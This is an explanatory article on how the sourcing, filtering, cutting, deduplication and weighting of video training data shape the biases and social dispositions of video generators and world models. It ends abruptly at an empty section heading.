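# How the curation of video and audio training data shapes the values and conduct of AI models

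## What a video corpus is and how a model learns from it

AI models that generate, describe or predict video first learn from a pretraining corpus, a very large and mostly unlabelled collection of footage, most of it taken from the web. The footage is usually divided into clips, each typically a single shot of a few seconds cut from a longer video. Curation means choosing which clips enter the corpus, how each one is described and how often it comes up in training. Software makes most of these choices because nobody can watch a corpus of this size. After pretraining comes post-training, in which the developer tunes the model for particular purposes, using chosen examples and ratings from people or other models.

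Text models go through the same two stages, and many experiments have tested how a text corpus affects a model's later behaviour. But hardly anyone has pretrained video models on different footage and then compared what the models depict or judge. Much of the evidence therefore comes from text and still images and applies to video only by inference.

### Three kinds of model

A video generator produces footage, often with sound, from a written prompt or an image. Most current generators learn by removing noise. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of the field, give the standard recipe. An encoder compresses a training clip into a compact array of numbers, $z_0$. The training program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, a little or a lot depending on a step number $k$, which gives a corrupted version $z_k$. The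 network receives $z_k$ together with the clip's description $c$ and outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$. Training then reduces the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, c) - \epsilon \big\|^2$$

To make a new video, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the description it was given in training.

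A video-language model takes in video and answers in text. A video encoder turns frames into numerical features, a connector converts those into a form that a large language model accepts, and the language model predicts its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers have usually trained the language model on an enormous amount of text before they train it on any video, so the opinion it gives about a scene may come more from that text than from video.

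World models predict what happens next. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), from the video company Runway, defines a world model as a system that forms its own internal picture of an environment and then simulates what will happen there. Some world models predict the coming frames themselves, while others predict only a summary of them. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model of the second kind, pretrained on over a million hours of internet video. Training hides patches of a clip, and the model predicts the features that an encoder would compute for the hidden parts. The loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual features. Because the model doesn't have to generate pixels, it can ignore details like the position of each blade of grass and focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a thrown ball. Many world models also take an action as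 input, such as a robot command or a camera movement, and predict its result.

The three kinds overlap more every year. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes an interactive simulator built on an ordinary audio-video generator, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) puts a reasoning model and a generator into one family. The term "world model" has no settled definition either. 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in a Chinese science daily, reports a classification that Fei-Fei Li and World Labs proposed in June 2026. It distinguishes renderers, which output pixels, simulators, which output geometry and physical state, and planners, which output actions. For questions about curation, the prediction task matters more than the label because it determines what the model learns from a clip.

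### Why footage teaches conduct

These training objectives measure only the gap between the model's prediction and the footage, not whether an act is kind, lawful or wise. Suppose four in five clips described as "a surgeon at work" show a man. A generator that fits those clips perfectly will show a man four times out of five when a user types those words, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

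The model also learns which events usually follow others. When a stranger drops a bag, whether the model expects people to help or walk past depends on which is more common in the corpus. It learns from bystanders' reactions too. If someone cuts into a queue and nobody turns round, the model has to predict both the act and the lack of objection to predict such footage well. Under V-JEPA 2's loss, the best single guess for any one feature is the median of the plausible outcomes, which favours the common continuation over the rare one.

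Footage also leaves out context that a model would need to judge an action. Wu and colleagues describe a video as a partial, lossy and time-ordered trace of the world behind it. The camera has one viewpoint, editing removes material, and the causes of an action often stay off screen. A clip from a bar can show a shove without the threat that came before it. From such clips, a model can learn that shoves happen in bars and roughly what people do next, but it gets little evidence about when a shove is justified.

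Some evidence suggests that models pick up sequences of human action. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2 after pretraining, trained a small classifier on top, and tested whether it could predict the next action in first-person kitchen videos. It scored 39.7 on a recall measure that allows five guesses, a 44% relative improvement over the previous best. The test covers conduct only in a narrow sense, because predicting the next step in a kitchen task requires little knowledge of how people treat each other.

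*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing manners. Its 135 prompts are based on 15 classic psychology experiments and leave out any hint of the expected outcome. In a typical scene, a girl cries on a bench with a fallen ice cream and a woman nearby, and the test is whether the generator shows the woman comforting her. An AI judge marked each video on five yes-or-no criteria. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6% overall and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 72.4%, while four open models scored between 27.6% and 48.3%. On queueing, Sora 2 Pro scored 82.5% and three of the open models scored 20%.

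So the better generators add considerate behaviour that nobody asked for, though the reason is harder to establish. The five points include visual stability and the rendering of gaze and gesture, so a low score may only mean that a model draws people badly. Outside researchers also have no access to Sora's training data, and can't tell whether the gap comes from the footage, the size of the model or post-training.

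Models also learn unwanted patterns, such as stereotypes, in the same way. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), a case study of three stereotypes, examined videos from Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 for ideas such as "blind people are reliant on others". The bias appeared in the dialogue and audio as well as in how the characters looked. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such bias occurs, but they show that checking only faces would miss some of it.

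### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model does, depicts or judges across many prompts, whereas a capability is what the model is able to do. Researchers who measure such tendencies often call them propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that prefers red and has to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The system may compare the numbers perfectly in both cases.

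Their mathematics makes the difference exact. More capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily with it. With a propensity there can be too much or too little, and success depends on falling inside a band:

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the edges of the acceptable band, $a$ sets how sharp those edges are, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the usual one for capability. In tests on six families of language models, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This evidence comes from text, but the formula is not specific to text.

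A simple example for a generator is whom it depicts as a surgeon. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used six open models to make still images, 100 for each combination of profession and portrait style. The surgeons were mostly men, and the nurses were all women.

Research on video has found much the same result for doctors. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos of a doctor. Across occupations, the strength of Sora's association with men closely followed the share of US workers in each occupation who are men (a correlation of 0.93).

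This is a disposition because the same kind of model can easily do otherwise. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) used the open generator Open-Sora to make 100 videos each of a CEO, a doctor, a nurse and a teacher "working". The CEOs and doctors were mostly men, and the nurses and teachers were mostly women. When the prompt named a gender, the videos consistently matched it.

Zhong and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, so the footage may not be the main cause. The encoder had learned from captioned still images before the generator used it, and adjusting its output shifted the gender balance without any retraining. But a bias that can be corrected at the encoder may have other sources, and the researchers did not train generators on different footage to measure how much the clips contributed.

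A video-language model's disposition can show in whether it calls a scene acceptable. For example, suppose two models are given a clip in which a man takes a phone out of his partner's hand and reads her messages. Both may describe the action equally well, but one may call it ordinary between couples while the other calls it controlling. The models have the same capability, at least on this clip, and if the difference persists over many such clips, it is a difference in disposition.

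Often there isn't a single right answer to score against. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had annotators watch first-person clips and write down the visible facts, the reasons those facts supply and the reasonable next actions. On 20 clips annotated twice, agreement was 0.91 for the reasons but 0.61 for the action finally chosen. People who see the same situation and weigh the same reasons still differ over what to do, and accuracy tests can miss a model's habit of favoring one defensible option over others. The range of defensible answers is wider still across cultures, which is why *VideoNorms* (2025) covers norms in two of them.

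The text a model was trained on remains a confounder here. *EgoNormia* (2025), a set of 1,853 questions about what a person ought to do in 1,077 first-person videos, helps by having models answer with no scene, then with a written description, then with the video. An answer that is the same with no scene as with the video can't have come from that clip. It could still have come from footage seen in training, and the test can't separate the effect of that footage from the effect of text.

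### From raw footage to training

Developers collect raw video, split it into clips, filter out those that fail technical or safety checks, write captions for the rest (usually with another AI model), remove near-duplicates, decide how much weight each source gets, and train the model. The order varies a little, and NVIDIA's published pipeline has seven stages before training. Other companies publish far less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) confirms in a few lines that the company captioned, filtered and deduplicated the data for its video generator, but gives no counts.

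Weighting gets the least attention of these steps, but it can change a corpus drastically. Assran and colleagues drew on 614 hours of Kinetics, a collection of short human-action videos, and 1.6 million hours of general YouTube footage. Although Kinetics was a negligible share of the hours, they gave both sources the same sampling weight, 0.188. Kinetics has about 733,000 items and the YouTube source has 19 million, so each Kinetics item was sampled roughly 26 times as often as each YouTube item.

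People can't do this work by hand because there is too much video. A person who watches video for 2,000 working hours a year would need 500 years to see a million hours once. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes starting with 35 million hours, which would take 17,500 person-years to watch. The company kept about 200 million clips of 5 to 60 seconds each, roughly 4% of the clips it had cut. Even at five seconds each, these would take about 140 person-years to watch. Developers only have to give a broad size range on EU disclosure forms.

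### How video differs from text

The words that make a passage of text threatening are on the page, but the meaning of a video is spread across time, picture and sound, and a single frame may contain none of it. A hand on a shoulder can be comforting or menacing depending on the previous ten seconds and the tone of voice. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a plain attribute such as the main character's gender is hard to read from one frame, because people leave the shot and return, and others pass through the background.

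*MM-MoralBench* (2024) offers weak evidence that seeing events unfold over time helps models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84 on moral judgments about video scenarios and 0.76 on still images, and two other models also did better on video. The test used only 50 generated videos, so the difference of 0.08 amounts to four scenarios.

Video is also harder to search than text. A string search can list every occurrence of a slur in a text corpus, but footage of a person being humiliated has no string to match. Searching titles, captions and speech transcripts finds only what somebody wrote down or said aloud. Alternatively, a model can compute an embedding for each clip, which is a list of numbers that is similar for similar clips, and a search can then look for the clips whose embeddings are closest to a query's. NVIDIA keeps a database for this purpose. This kind of search ranks clips by similarity,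 but it may miss relevant ones, and it can't find a distinction that the embedding model never learned to make.

Each video also takes a lot of computation and storage. V-JEPA 2 cuts video into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels square, so 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels become 2,048 tokens, and 64 frames at 384 by 384 become 18,432, about as many as a long book chapter. A large video corpus takes up petabytes, each a million gigabytes. The ways developers reduce these demands affect what gets noticed. NVIDIA runs its most discerning filter, a video-language model, last because it needs the most computation, so simpler and cruder scores have already removed many clips by then. Models that take video as input also reduce computation by sampling fewer frames or compressing them more. Wu and colleagues warn that strong compression can remove small objects and brief events, so a model could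 miss a slap, which lasts well under a second.

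## Where the footage comes from and whom it shows

Most of the footage in public video datasets comes from YouTube. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024 back to their original sources by hand. Of these, 3,717 hold text, 95 speech and 104 video. YouTube supplied 71% of the video and 69% of the speech. The researchers put this at nearly a million hours of each, against less than 100,000 for any other source, but their own totals of 1.13 million hours of video and 775,000 of speech imply about 800,000 and 530,000 hours from YouTube.

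Before 2017, speech datasets came mostly from telephone calls, audiobooks and people who agreed to record themselves. Video datasets began to shift from films and stock collections to uploaded videos around 2013. Films and audiobooks are edited before release, but almost anyone can upload a video, so the newer video datasets probably contain more everyday behaviour and footage that was checked less.

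The audit covers only public datasets, and universities and other academic bodies made about seven in ten of the video datasets. Companies have since used far more footage. The YouTube footage alone in V-JEPA 2's training data exceeds all 104 public video datasets combined, and NVIDIA started with about 30 times their total. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that private collections may fill some of the gaps they found in the public datasets, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

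### Who makes the datasets, and on what terms

To measure how concentrated this work is, Longpre and colleagues assigned each dataset to the countries where its makers are headquartered and computed a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every country contributes equally and approaches 1 if one country contributes everything. The coefficient was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. It would be 0.74 if, for example, one of ten countries made 84% of everything and the other nine shared the rest equally. None of the three figures has changed significantly since 2013, even though more countries now take part. North American and European organisations account for 60% of the video hours, and African and South American ones for less than 0.2%.

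These numbers concern the people who build datasets, not the people who appear in them. If a laboratory in Indiana collected footage from Lagos, the audit would count its dataset as American.

The people who assemble a dataset usually attach a licence to it, but the footage is still subject to the terms of the site it came from, and the two often conflict. Only 32% of the video datasets have licences that rule out commercial use, yet 99% of the video hours come from sources that restrict it in some way. For speech, the figures are 33% and 78%. Another 36% of the video datasets have no licence or statement of intended use.

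YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos uploaded under a permissive licence, but give Google a broad right to use uploads for its own business. So a developer who follows the terms will have a different corpus from one who ignores them. If courts uphold the terms, Google can build a corpus that no competitor can lawfully copy. Creators have sued NVIDIA and OpenAI over training on YouTube videos.

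### Choices made before any filter runs

Collecting footage involves choosing which platforms to search, with which words and in which languages. *AViD Dataset* (Piergiovanni and Ryoo, 2020) showed how much these choices matter. Most of the footage in Kinetics, the collection of human-action clips that Meta later upweighted, came from searching YouTube in English. To build AViD, Piergiovanni and Ryoo translated a similar list of actions into 22 languages, including Swahili and Hindi, and searched several sites, including Flickr, Instagram and the Chinese platform Youku. They then trained the same network on each collection and tested it on AViD clips from different regions.

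| Region | Share of Kinetics-400 | Share of AViD | Accuracy after training on Kinetics-400 | Accuracy after training on AViD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59.0% | 32.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Latin America | 3.4% | 18.6% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Europe | 21.4% | 19.7% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Asia | 11.8% | 20.5% | 61.5% | 74.9% |
| Africa | 0.8% | 8.7% | 58.4% | 71.4% |

The Kinetics shares come from its team's internal location data. North America's share is 96.2% when measured by public location tags, so any such figure depends heavily on how one locates a video. The accuracy test also favours AViD, since all the test clips came from it. But AViD's advantage was only 2.4 points on North American clips, compared with 13 on African ones, which suggests that the missing regions caused most of the loss in accuracy.

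This test measures recognition, which is a capability, but judgment depends on it. People greet each other differently in different countries, and a model that has learned only some of these greetings may mistake another for something else. It would then have trouble judging whether the person was polite.

Licences and privacy rules also change what a dataset contains. Piergiovanni and Ryoo used only videos under Creative Commons licences, which let others copy and alter a work, so they left out videos from people who had never chosen such a licence. They also blurred every face, and had to drop actions such as smiling because nobody could recognise them afterwards.

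Search engines also bias the selection of footage. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) reports that YouTube returned only 597 videos for "cats" and 251 for an empty query. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) warn in *TubeStats and TokStats* that keyword searches return too many popular videos, because platforms gain more from showing those than a representative sample.

Some dataset makers choose videos for their popularity. For *3MASSIV*, Gupta, Mittal and colleagues (2022) selected short videos from the Indian app Moj based on user engagement. The videos cover 11 languages. Comedy and romance are the largest categories, and the labels include pranks and "fails". Training on such footage would expose a model to many scenes of people tricking each other for an audience.

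Men and women don't appear equally often either. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labels on a large web collection of captioned still images and found that about 42% of the people outlined were men and 35% were women. Zhong and colleagues traced much of the gender bias in video generators to text encoders, which learn from captioned images, so the imbalance can reach a generator through its text encoder rather than its footage.

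### What people actually upload

YouTube offers no way to draw a random sample, so researchers guess. Each video has an identifier drawn from $2^{64}$ possibilities, about 18.4 quintillion. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, generated identifiers at random and checked which ones led to a video. If $n$ guesses turn up $k$ videos, the estimated size of the platform is

$$\hat N = 2^{64}\,\frac{k}{n}$$

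The method takes over a billion guesses to find one video. Even with shortcuts, such as using a search engine that ignores capitalization, a university computing cluster took months to find about 10,000 videos. The team now uses a faster method, which finds only videos with a hyphen in the identifier but gives similar results.

The estimates are close to YouTube's own figure. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that YouTube announced in 2025 that users had uploaded "over 20 billion" videos. The team ran its scripts the next day and estimated that there were 19.4 billion public ones. The median video has 41 views, and only 4% have more than 10,000. English accounts for 28% of the videos, and about 20 languages have at least 1% each.

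Little of what the researchers watched was professional. They found video games, religious services, homework assignments, family birthdays, classified ads and condominium board meetings. Many Hindi videos seemed to be meant for relatives, and their comments were full of endearments. A random sample of YouTube would therefore contain much more everyday behavior than a corpus drawn from search results or popular channels. A video generator trained on that sample might depict family dinners as more ordinary, but most of the people in the footage weren't performing for strangers, let alone to train a model.

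Many of them are children. The same team reported in The Conversation that nearly a fifth of random videos with a visible face probably included someone under 13, based on a preliminary sample of 250 videos. In a much larger study, *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how the app builds its identifiers and requested nearly every post from selected minutes of one day in April 2024. Their classifier found children in 18% of the videos, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 25%.

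A developer can't avoid footage of children by taking only popular videos. According to Kidscreen's *Want to draw in YouTube views?* (2019), the Pew Research Center looked at every video that high-subscriber channels posted in one week and found that those featuring children drew nearly three times as many views as the rest.

### The platform as a first filter

A developer who collects footage from a platform inherits the platform's selections. Recommendations drive almost three-quarters of YouTube's traffic, so any rule that keeps clips with many views carries the effects of those recommendations into the corpus. On TikTok, Steel and colleagues found that the global south produced 81% of posts, but that these averaged 1,500 views, compared with 2,200 for all posts and 6,300 for posts from the United States. A view threshold would therefore reduce the global south's share of the footage.

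Moderation removes some videos, but those that remain aren't necessarily safe. In the TikTok study, two to seven months after posting, 1.18% of all posts ever made had failed an audit and another 7.41% were still under review. Users had withdrawn far more. About 23% of posts were private and another 23% had been deleted, while TikTok reports removing only about 1% itself. The deleted share was 12% after 26 days and 20% after 215, so a developer who collects footage early will keep some that users later took down.

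None of this shows how much harmful footage gets past the moderators. It may be rare. In 2021 Zuckerman and McGrady's group searched transcripts from channels that others had flagged for extremism, and even there it had trouble finding the language it was looking for. But transcripts leave out what people do on camera, and even if only one public YouTube video in 10,000 were seriously harmful, that would be about 1.9 million videos.

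YouTube requires uploaders to be at least 13, a rule that outsiders can partly check. The Massachusetts team often saw much younger children who appeared to have made the videos themselves. The researchers couldn't determine whether parents had helped, so this doesn't prove that the rule fails, but it does make the rule a poor guarantee that no children appear in the footage.

Moderation also varies by language. Zheng and colleagues describe a study that combined their samples with the staffing figures platforms must publish in the EU to measure how unevenly platforms divide moderators among languages. Searching in 22 languages broadens an English-heavy corpus, but it may also bring in more footage that no competent speaker of the language has reviewed.

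Platforms also permit plenty that a developer might not want a model to imitate. Michigan Medicine's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches* reports a study in which more than half of the thumbnails had "shocking, dramatic or outrageous" messaging, which can comply with platform rules. *YouTube Children's Videos*, by Paolillo, Harper and colleagues, found that videos for children bear the "heavy imprint" of commercial incentives centred on YouTube's algorithm. Platform rules exist to keep a service legal and acceptable to its users and advertisers, so a developer choosing examples of conduct needs a stricter standard.

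Checking any of this is getting harder because YouTube increasingly blocks automated requests. Zheng and colleagues attribute the blocking at least partly to companies scraping the site for training data. The blocks also interrupt the random sampling that might show what those companies took.

### Footage made by other models

Some developers deliberately put generated footage into their datasets. Longpre and colleagues note that one 2024 collection, VidProM, added nearly seven million generated videos and noticeably changed the mix of sources for public video data. Crawlers also collect generated footage by accident from platforms where people have posted it.

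*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text-to-video services will produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. The lower figure is about a third of the number of public videos on YouTube in 2025, as estimated from random samples. It rests mostly on companies' own disclosures, and one service, Grok Imagine, accounts for 3.8 billion. The researchers' own measurements, from OpenAI's public Sora feed and a counter on HeyGen's website, come to 133 million a year. Many generated videos never leave their maker's account, so the share that reaches a crawler is unknown.

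The videos that viewers see are easier to observe. The Decoder describes a test in which Kapwing, a video-editing company, opened a new YouTube account and logged the first 500 Shorts in its feed, 104 of which were AI-generated. One account is weak evidence, and Kapwing could not tell whether the cause was the recommendation system or the volume of uploads. Payments to creators do encourage volume. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes platforms paying creators for viral videos, including generated ones, while also expanding labelling.

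Developers can't remove all AI-generated video by relying on labels. TikTok had tagged 0.5% of posts in the 2024 sample as AI-generated, and Steel and colleagues found other AI-generated posts without a tag. Some AI-generated video also doesn't come from video generators. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes explainer videos that spread in autumn 2026, for which a language model writes a program that draws every frame. The platforms have not published counts of these videos.

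One way generated footage could harm later models is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the last. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that image generators trained this way drift from making new pictures towards reproducing their training examples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start the process. But *Position* (2025) points out that many of the prominent results rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all their real data at every round. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also found that keeping the real images reduced the damage. Since decades of camera footage are still available, outright collapse of video models seems unlikely.

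The other danger is that a new model inherits an older model's biases, which can happen even without collapse. Suppose 60% of the doctors in a corpus are men, and curators then replace a fifth of the doctor clips with output from a generator that shows doctors as men 90% of the time. The next model then learns from a corpus in which 66% of the doctors are men.

Post-training can strengthen the inherited habit. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "a person is baking cookies" to compare a video generator before and after tuning it towards pictures people preferred. The preference data strongly favoured white people, and the scoring models trained on it amplified the bias. Tuning then changed how often the generator showed men or women, though the direction depended on the scoring model, and made those portrayals steadier from frame to frame.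 If people post such videos and another company scrapes them, the effects of one developer's post-training enter another's pretraining data. This last step is an inference, because Cai and colleagues did not track where the videos went. But tuning also made the footage look better, which may help it pass filters that reject shaky home video.

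## How clips are cut, scored and chosen

Before training begins, developers discard most of the footage they collect, and few explain exactly how they choose what to keep. *VidaForge* (2026), which presents open software for comparing ways of curating video, counted the words about data processing in reports on leading video models and found few or none in many of them. NVIDIA does list its seven processing stages, and *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* describes how the company applied them to more than 200 million raw videos.

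| Stage | What the software does | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Finds the cuts in each video and separates the shots | Transitions, and clips under 5 seconds |
| Transcoding | Re-encodes each clip | Nothing reported |
| Cropping | Finds black borders and padding | The borders |
| Filtering | Scores each clip for looks, motion, overlaid text and several kinds of defect, then sorts the survivors by content | Clips that fail any score, and also games, animation and cartoons |
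| Captioning | Has another AI model describe each five-second window | Nothing reported |
| Semantic deduplication | Groups clips with similar content and compares them in pairs | All but the highest-resolution version |
| Sharding | Files the clips by content type, resolution, shape and length | Nothing |

NVIDIA's previous pipeline kept 30% of its clips, but this one kept only about 4% of more than 6 billion. The company doesn't report how many clips each filter removed, but the share could be this low without any single filter being strict. The pipeline has eight steps (filtering on six scores, excluding games and cartoons, and deduplication), and if each kept two-thirds of the clips, 3.9% would remain.

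NVIDIA has since built a new data platform for *Cosmos 3* that lets engineers easily add or change stages. Other developers use different units to report how much data they keep. *LynnReal-Omni* (2026), for example, reports keeping about 0.6% of the original data, measured by storage size, though some of that reduction may come from re-encoding.

### Cutting and cropping

Software finds the boundaries between shots by detecting abrupt changes from one frame to the next. Where it cuts determines how much of an event each training clip shows. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), a report on world models for robotics, gives the example of a gripper that approaches a cup, grasps it and lifts it. A cut during the grasp puts the approach in one clip and the lift in another, so neither shows the whole action. Similarly, if a quarrel were cut between an insult and the apology, neither clip would show both.

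Developers choose very different clip lengths. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) caps clips at 12 seconds but lets one clip contain several shots. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), on a small generator from Motif Technologies, describes deliberately cutting video into too many segments, then rejoining neighbours with similar embeddings and discarding anything under two seconds. *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026), on a generator that streams long videos while the user changes the prompt, allows clips of 3 to 240 seconds and keeps adjacent shots together when they form one event. A four-minute clip can show both a quarrel and its resolution, which a 12-second clip rarely can.

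A minimum shot length also favors video with fewer cuts. *ZEGO* (2026), which describes a search for first-person footage of hands at work, tested its pipeline on 200 web videos that had not been preselected, totaling 117.55 hours and 44,071 shots. Requiring shots to be longer than 10 seconds removed 86% of the shots but only 29% of the running time, because the short shots came from heavily edited passages. A further filter for suitable movement left 8.8% of the hours.

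Cropping can save a clip that a filter would otherwise drop. Seedance's developers crop around logos, watermarks and subtitles. Motif's software reads the text in sampled frames and crops away any near the top or bottom edge that appears in at least half of them, so it ignores a shop sign that the camera passes. NVIDIA removes the whole clip if it has too much overlaid text. *StrucPhysVideo* warns that rejecting every clip with text would remove those showing a printed label on a bottle as well as those with an advertising banner. Such a rule would also remove footage of placards at a demonstration and any interview with subtitles, which people often add because the speaker uses another language.

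### How a clip gets its scores

NVIDIA's *Filtering*, a documentation page for the company's curation software, describes how the software scores motion. Compressed video already contains motion vectors, which record how far blocks of the picture shift between frames. The software samples these twice a second over half of the clip and averages them. It drops the clip if the average is below 0.00098, or if motion in the part of the picture that moves least is below a much lower cutoff. The software runs this test first because it takes little compute.

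Motif's developers instead estimate optical flow, the apparent movement of each point in the picture, and remove clips that are nearly static and clips with a great deal of motion, which often contain cuts or a shaking camera. *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026) sets its limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of 242,109 reference clips. Such a rule removes a tenth of the reference clips, however good they are.

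A motion filter that removes clips with very little or very much motion may also remove recognisable kinds of behaviour. It may drop a scene of two people sitting quietly beside a hospital bed because they hardly move, and a bystander's video of a street fight because the movement is fast and the camera is unsteady. The filter does not measure care or violence, and none of these reports gives the number of such scenes lost.

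To give a frame an aesthetic score, a model computes an embedding of it, and a small network trained on people's ratings of pictures converts the embedding into a number. The developer then combines the frame scores into one score for the clip. NVIDIA's software uses the lowest frame score by default, which removes clips with one bad moment, such as when someone knocks the camera. At the cutoff of 3.5 in NVIDIA's example, a clip whose frames score 5, 5, 5 and 3 fails with a score of 3, but would pass with 4.5 if the scores were averaged. Motif's developers use the average and raise the cutoff for higher-resolution training.

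They also compute brightness from the red, green and blue values of each pixel:

$$L = 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B$$

and drop the darkest and brightest clips. The stated purpose is to remove badly exposed footage, but the dark end also contains streets at night and homes with poor lighting.

NVIDIA's remaining filters check for compression damage, then for faults such as a video playing inside another video, and finally for a list of problems that only a video-language model can recognise. Developers usually run safety classifiers around this stage. Visko's developers set separate cutoffs for each type of content and source, because normal values differ between sports, animation and low-light scenes. This should keep some night footage that a single cutoff would remove.

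Some filters select clips by the people in them. NVIDIA supplements its general corpus with sets of clips on five subjects, including human movement. A clip enters the human movement set only if people appear in more than 40% of its frames, no frame shows more than eight of them, and at least one person fills 3% of the picture. The limit of eight excludes full classrooms, wedding parties and demonstrations. *Avatar V* (2026), on a generator of human avatars, describes a ten-stage process that also requires a face to be present for part of the clip. This may exclude people filmed from behind and, depending on the detector, people who cover their faces.

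### Duplicates, balance and late training

Web footage contains many copies, and a model that trains on the same clip hundreds of times may memorise it. To find copies, developers compare embeddings by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Motif's software represents each video by its tenth frame, which avoids opening logos, and links any two videos with a similarity above 0.9. From each group of linked videos, it keeps the one with the best weighted score for resolution (50%), frame rate (30%) and file size (20%).

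Semantic deduplication also removes clips that merely have similar content. Comparing every pair among 200 million clips would take about 20 quadrillion comparisons, so NVIDIA first sorts the clips into clusters and compares pairs only within each cluster. It then keeps the highest-resolution version, whereas Seedance's developers keep the one with the best quality score. If the clips are true copies, this choice affects only the picture, but if they show different people doing much the same thing, it also affects who stays in the dataset and favors those filmed with better cameras.

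Deduplication also changes how common an event is in the corpus. If a thousand accounts repost one cruel prank, deduplication helps the model learn from it only once, as it should. But if the software treats a thousand separate birthday parties as near-duplicates, it removes evidence that birthday parties are ordinary. The similarity cutoff determines which happens more often, and developers have no neutral way to set it.

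Visko's developers acknowledge that strict quality filtering can leave a "clean but narrow" training set. They therefore count clips by subject, event, type of motion, visual style, language context and other properties, then train the model on common kinds less often and rare kinds more often. Seedance's developers do the same and also seek more footage of rare categories. NVIDIA sorts clips into 26 content types for this purpose. The properties named in these reports don't include the gender or age of the people shown, so a corpus could have the planned amount of cooking and sport while the people in it became less varied.

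Selection narrows as training proceeds. Visko's model trains first on everything that passed the safety filter, then on a rebalanced set that also passed the quality filters, and finally on clips that human reviewers chose for composition, clarity and natural motion. Motif moves from tiny pictures to 720p video, with stricter limits at each step, and its last stage uses only video that a video-language model tagged "Dynamic".

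The last set is small but important. *Motif-Video 2B* describes its purpose as shifting the model's output towards the best-looking part of the training data. To assemble the set for the last stages, the developers tested the model, found the subjects it drew worst and added clips of those. People dominated the still images, but the video moved towards transport, sports and animals. Adding clips of the worst-drawn subjects is a sensible way to improve a generator, but it gives no particular weight to quiet scenes of people dealing with each other.

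### How small differences in pass rates add up

These filters can change who appears in a corpus without measuring anything about people. In *AlayaWorld* (2026), as in most pipelines, a clip has to pass every stage, so differences between groups multiply. Suppose two groups of people each appear in half of the clips. Clips of the first group pass each of three filters 80% of the time, and clips of the second pass 70% of the time, perhaps because more of them come from cheap phones in dim rooms. The survivors are $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ of the first group's clips and $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of the second's. The second group's share of the corpus is now

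$$\frac{0.343}{0.512 + 0.343} \approx 40\%$$

With six such filters it would be 31%. In general, if group $g$ starts with share $s_g$ and a fraction $p_{g,i}$ of its clips pass filter $i$, its share after $n$ filters is

$$s_g' = \frac{s_g \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{g,i}}{\sum_h s_h \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{h,i}}$$

where the sum runs over all the groups. Each pass rate has to count only clips that survived the earlier filters. This matters because filters often reject the same clips, as *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* points out. A dark, shaky clip may fail three tests at once. If all three filters in the example rejected exactly the same clips, the second group would fall only to 47%.

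A developer would have to measure the groups to notice the drop to 40%, and could then restore equal shares by showing the second group's clips about 1.5 times as often as the first's. But repetition can't bring back the scenes that the filters removed, so the model would train more often on the second group's brightest and steadiest footage.

### What audits of image filters found

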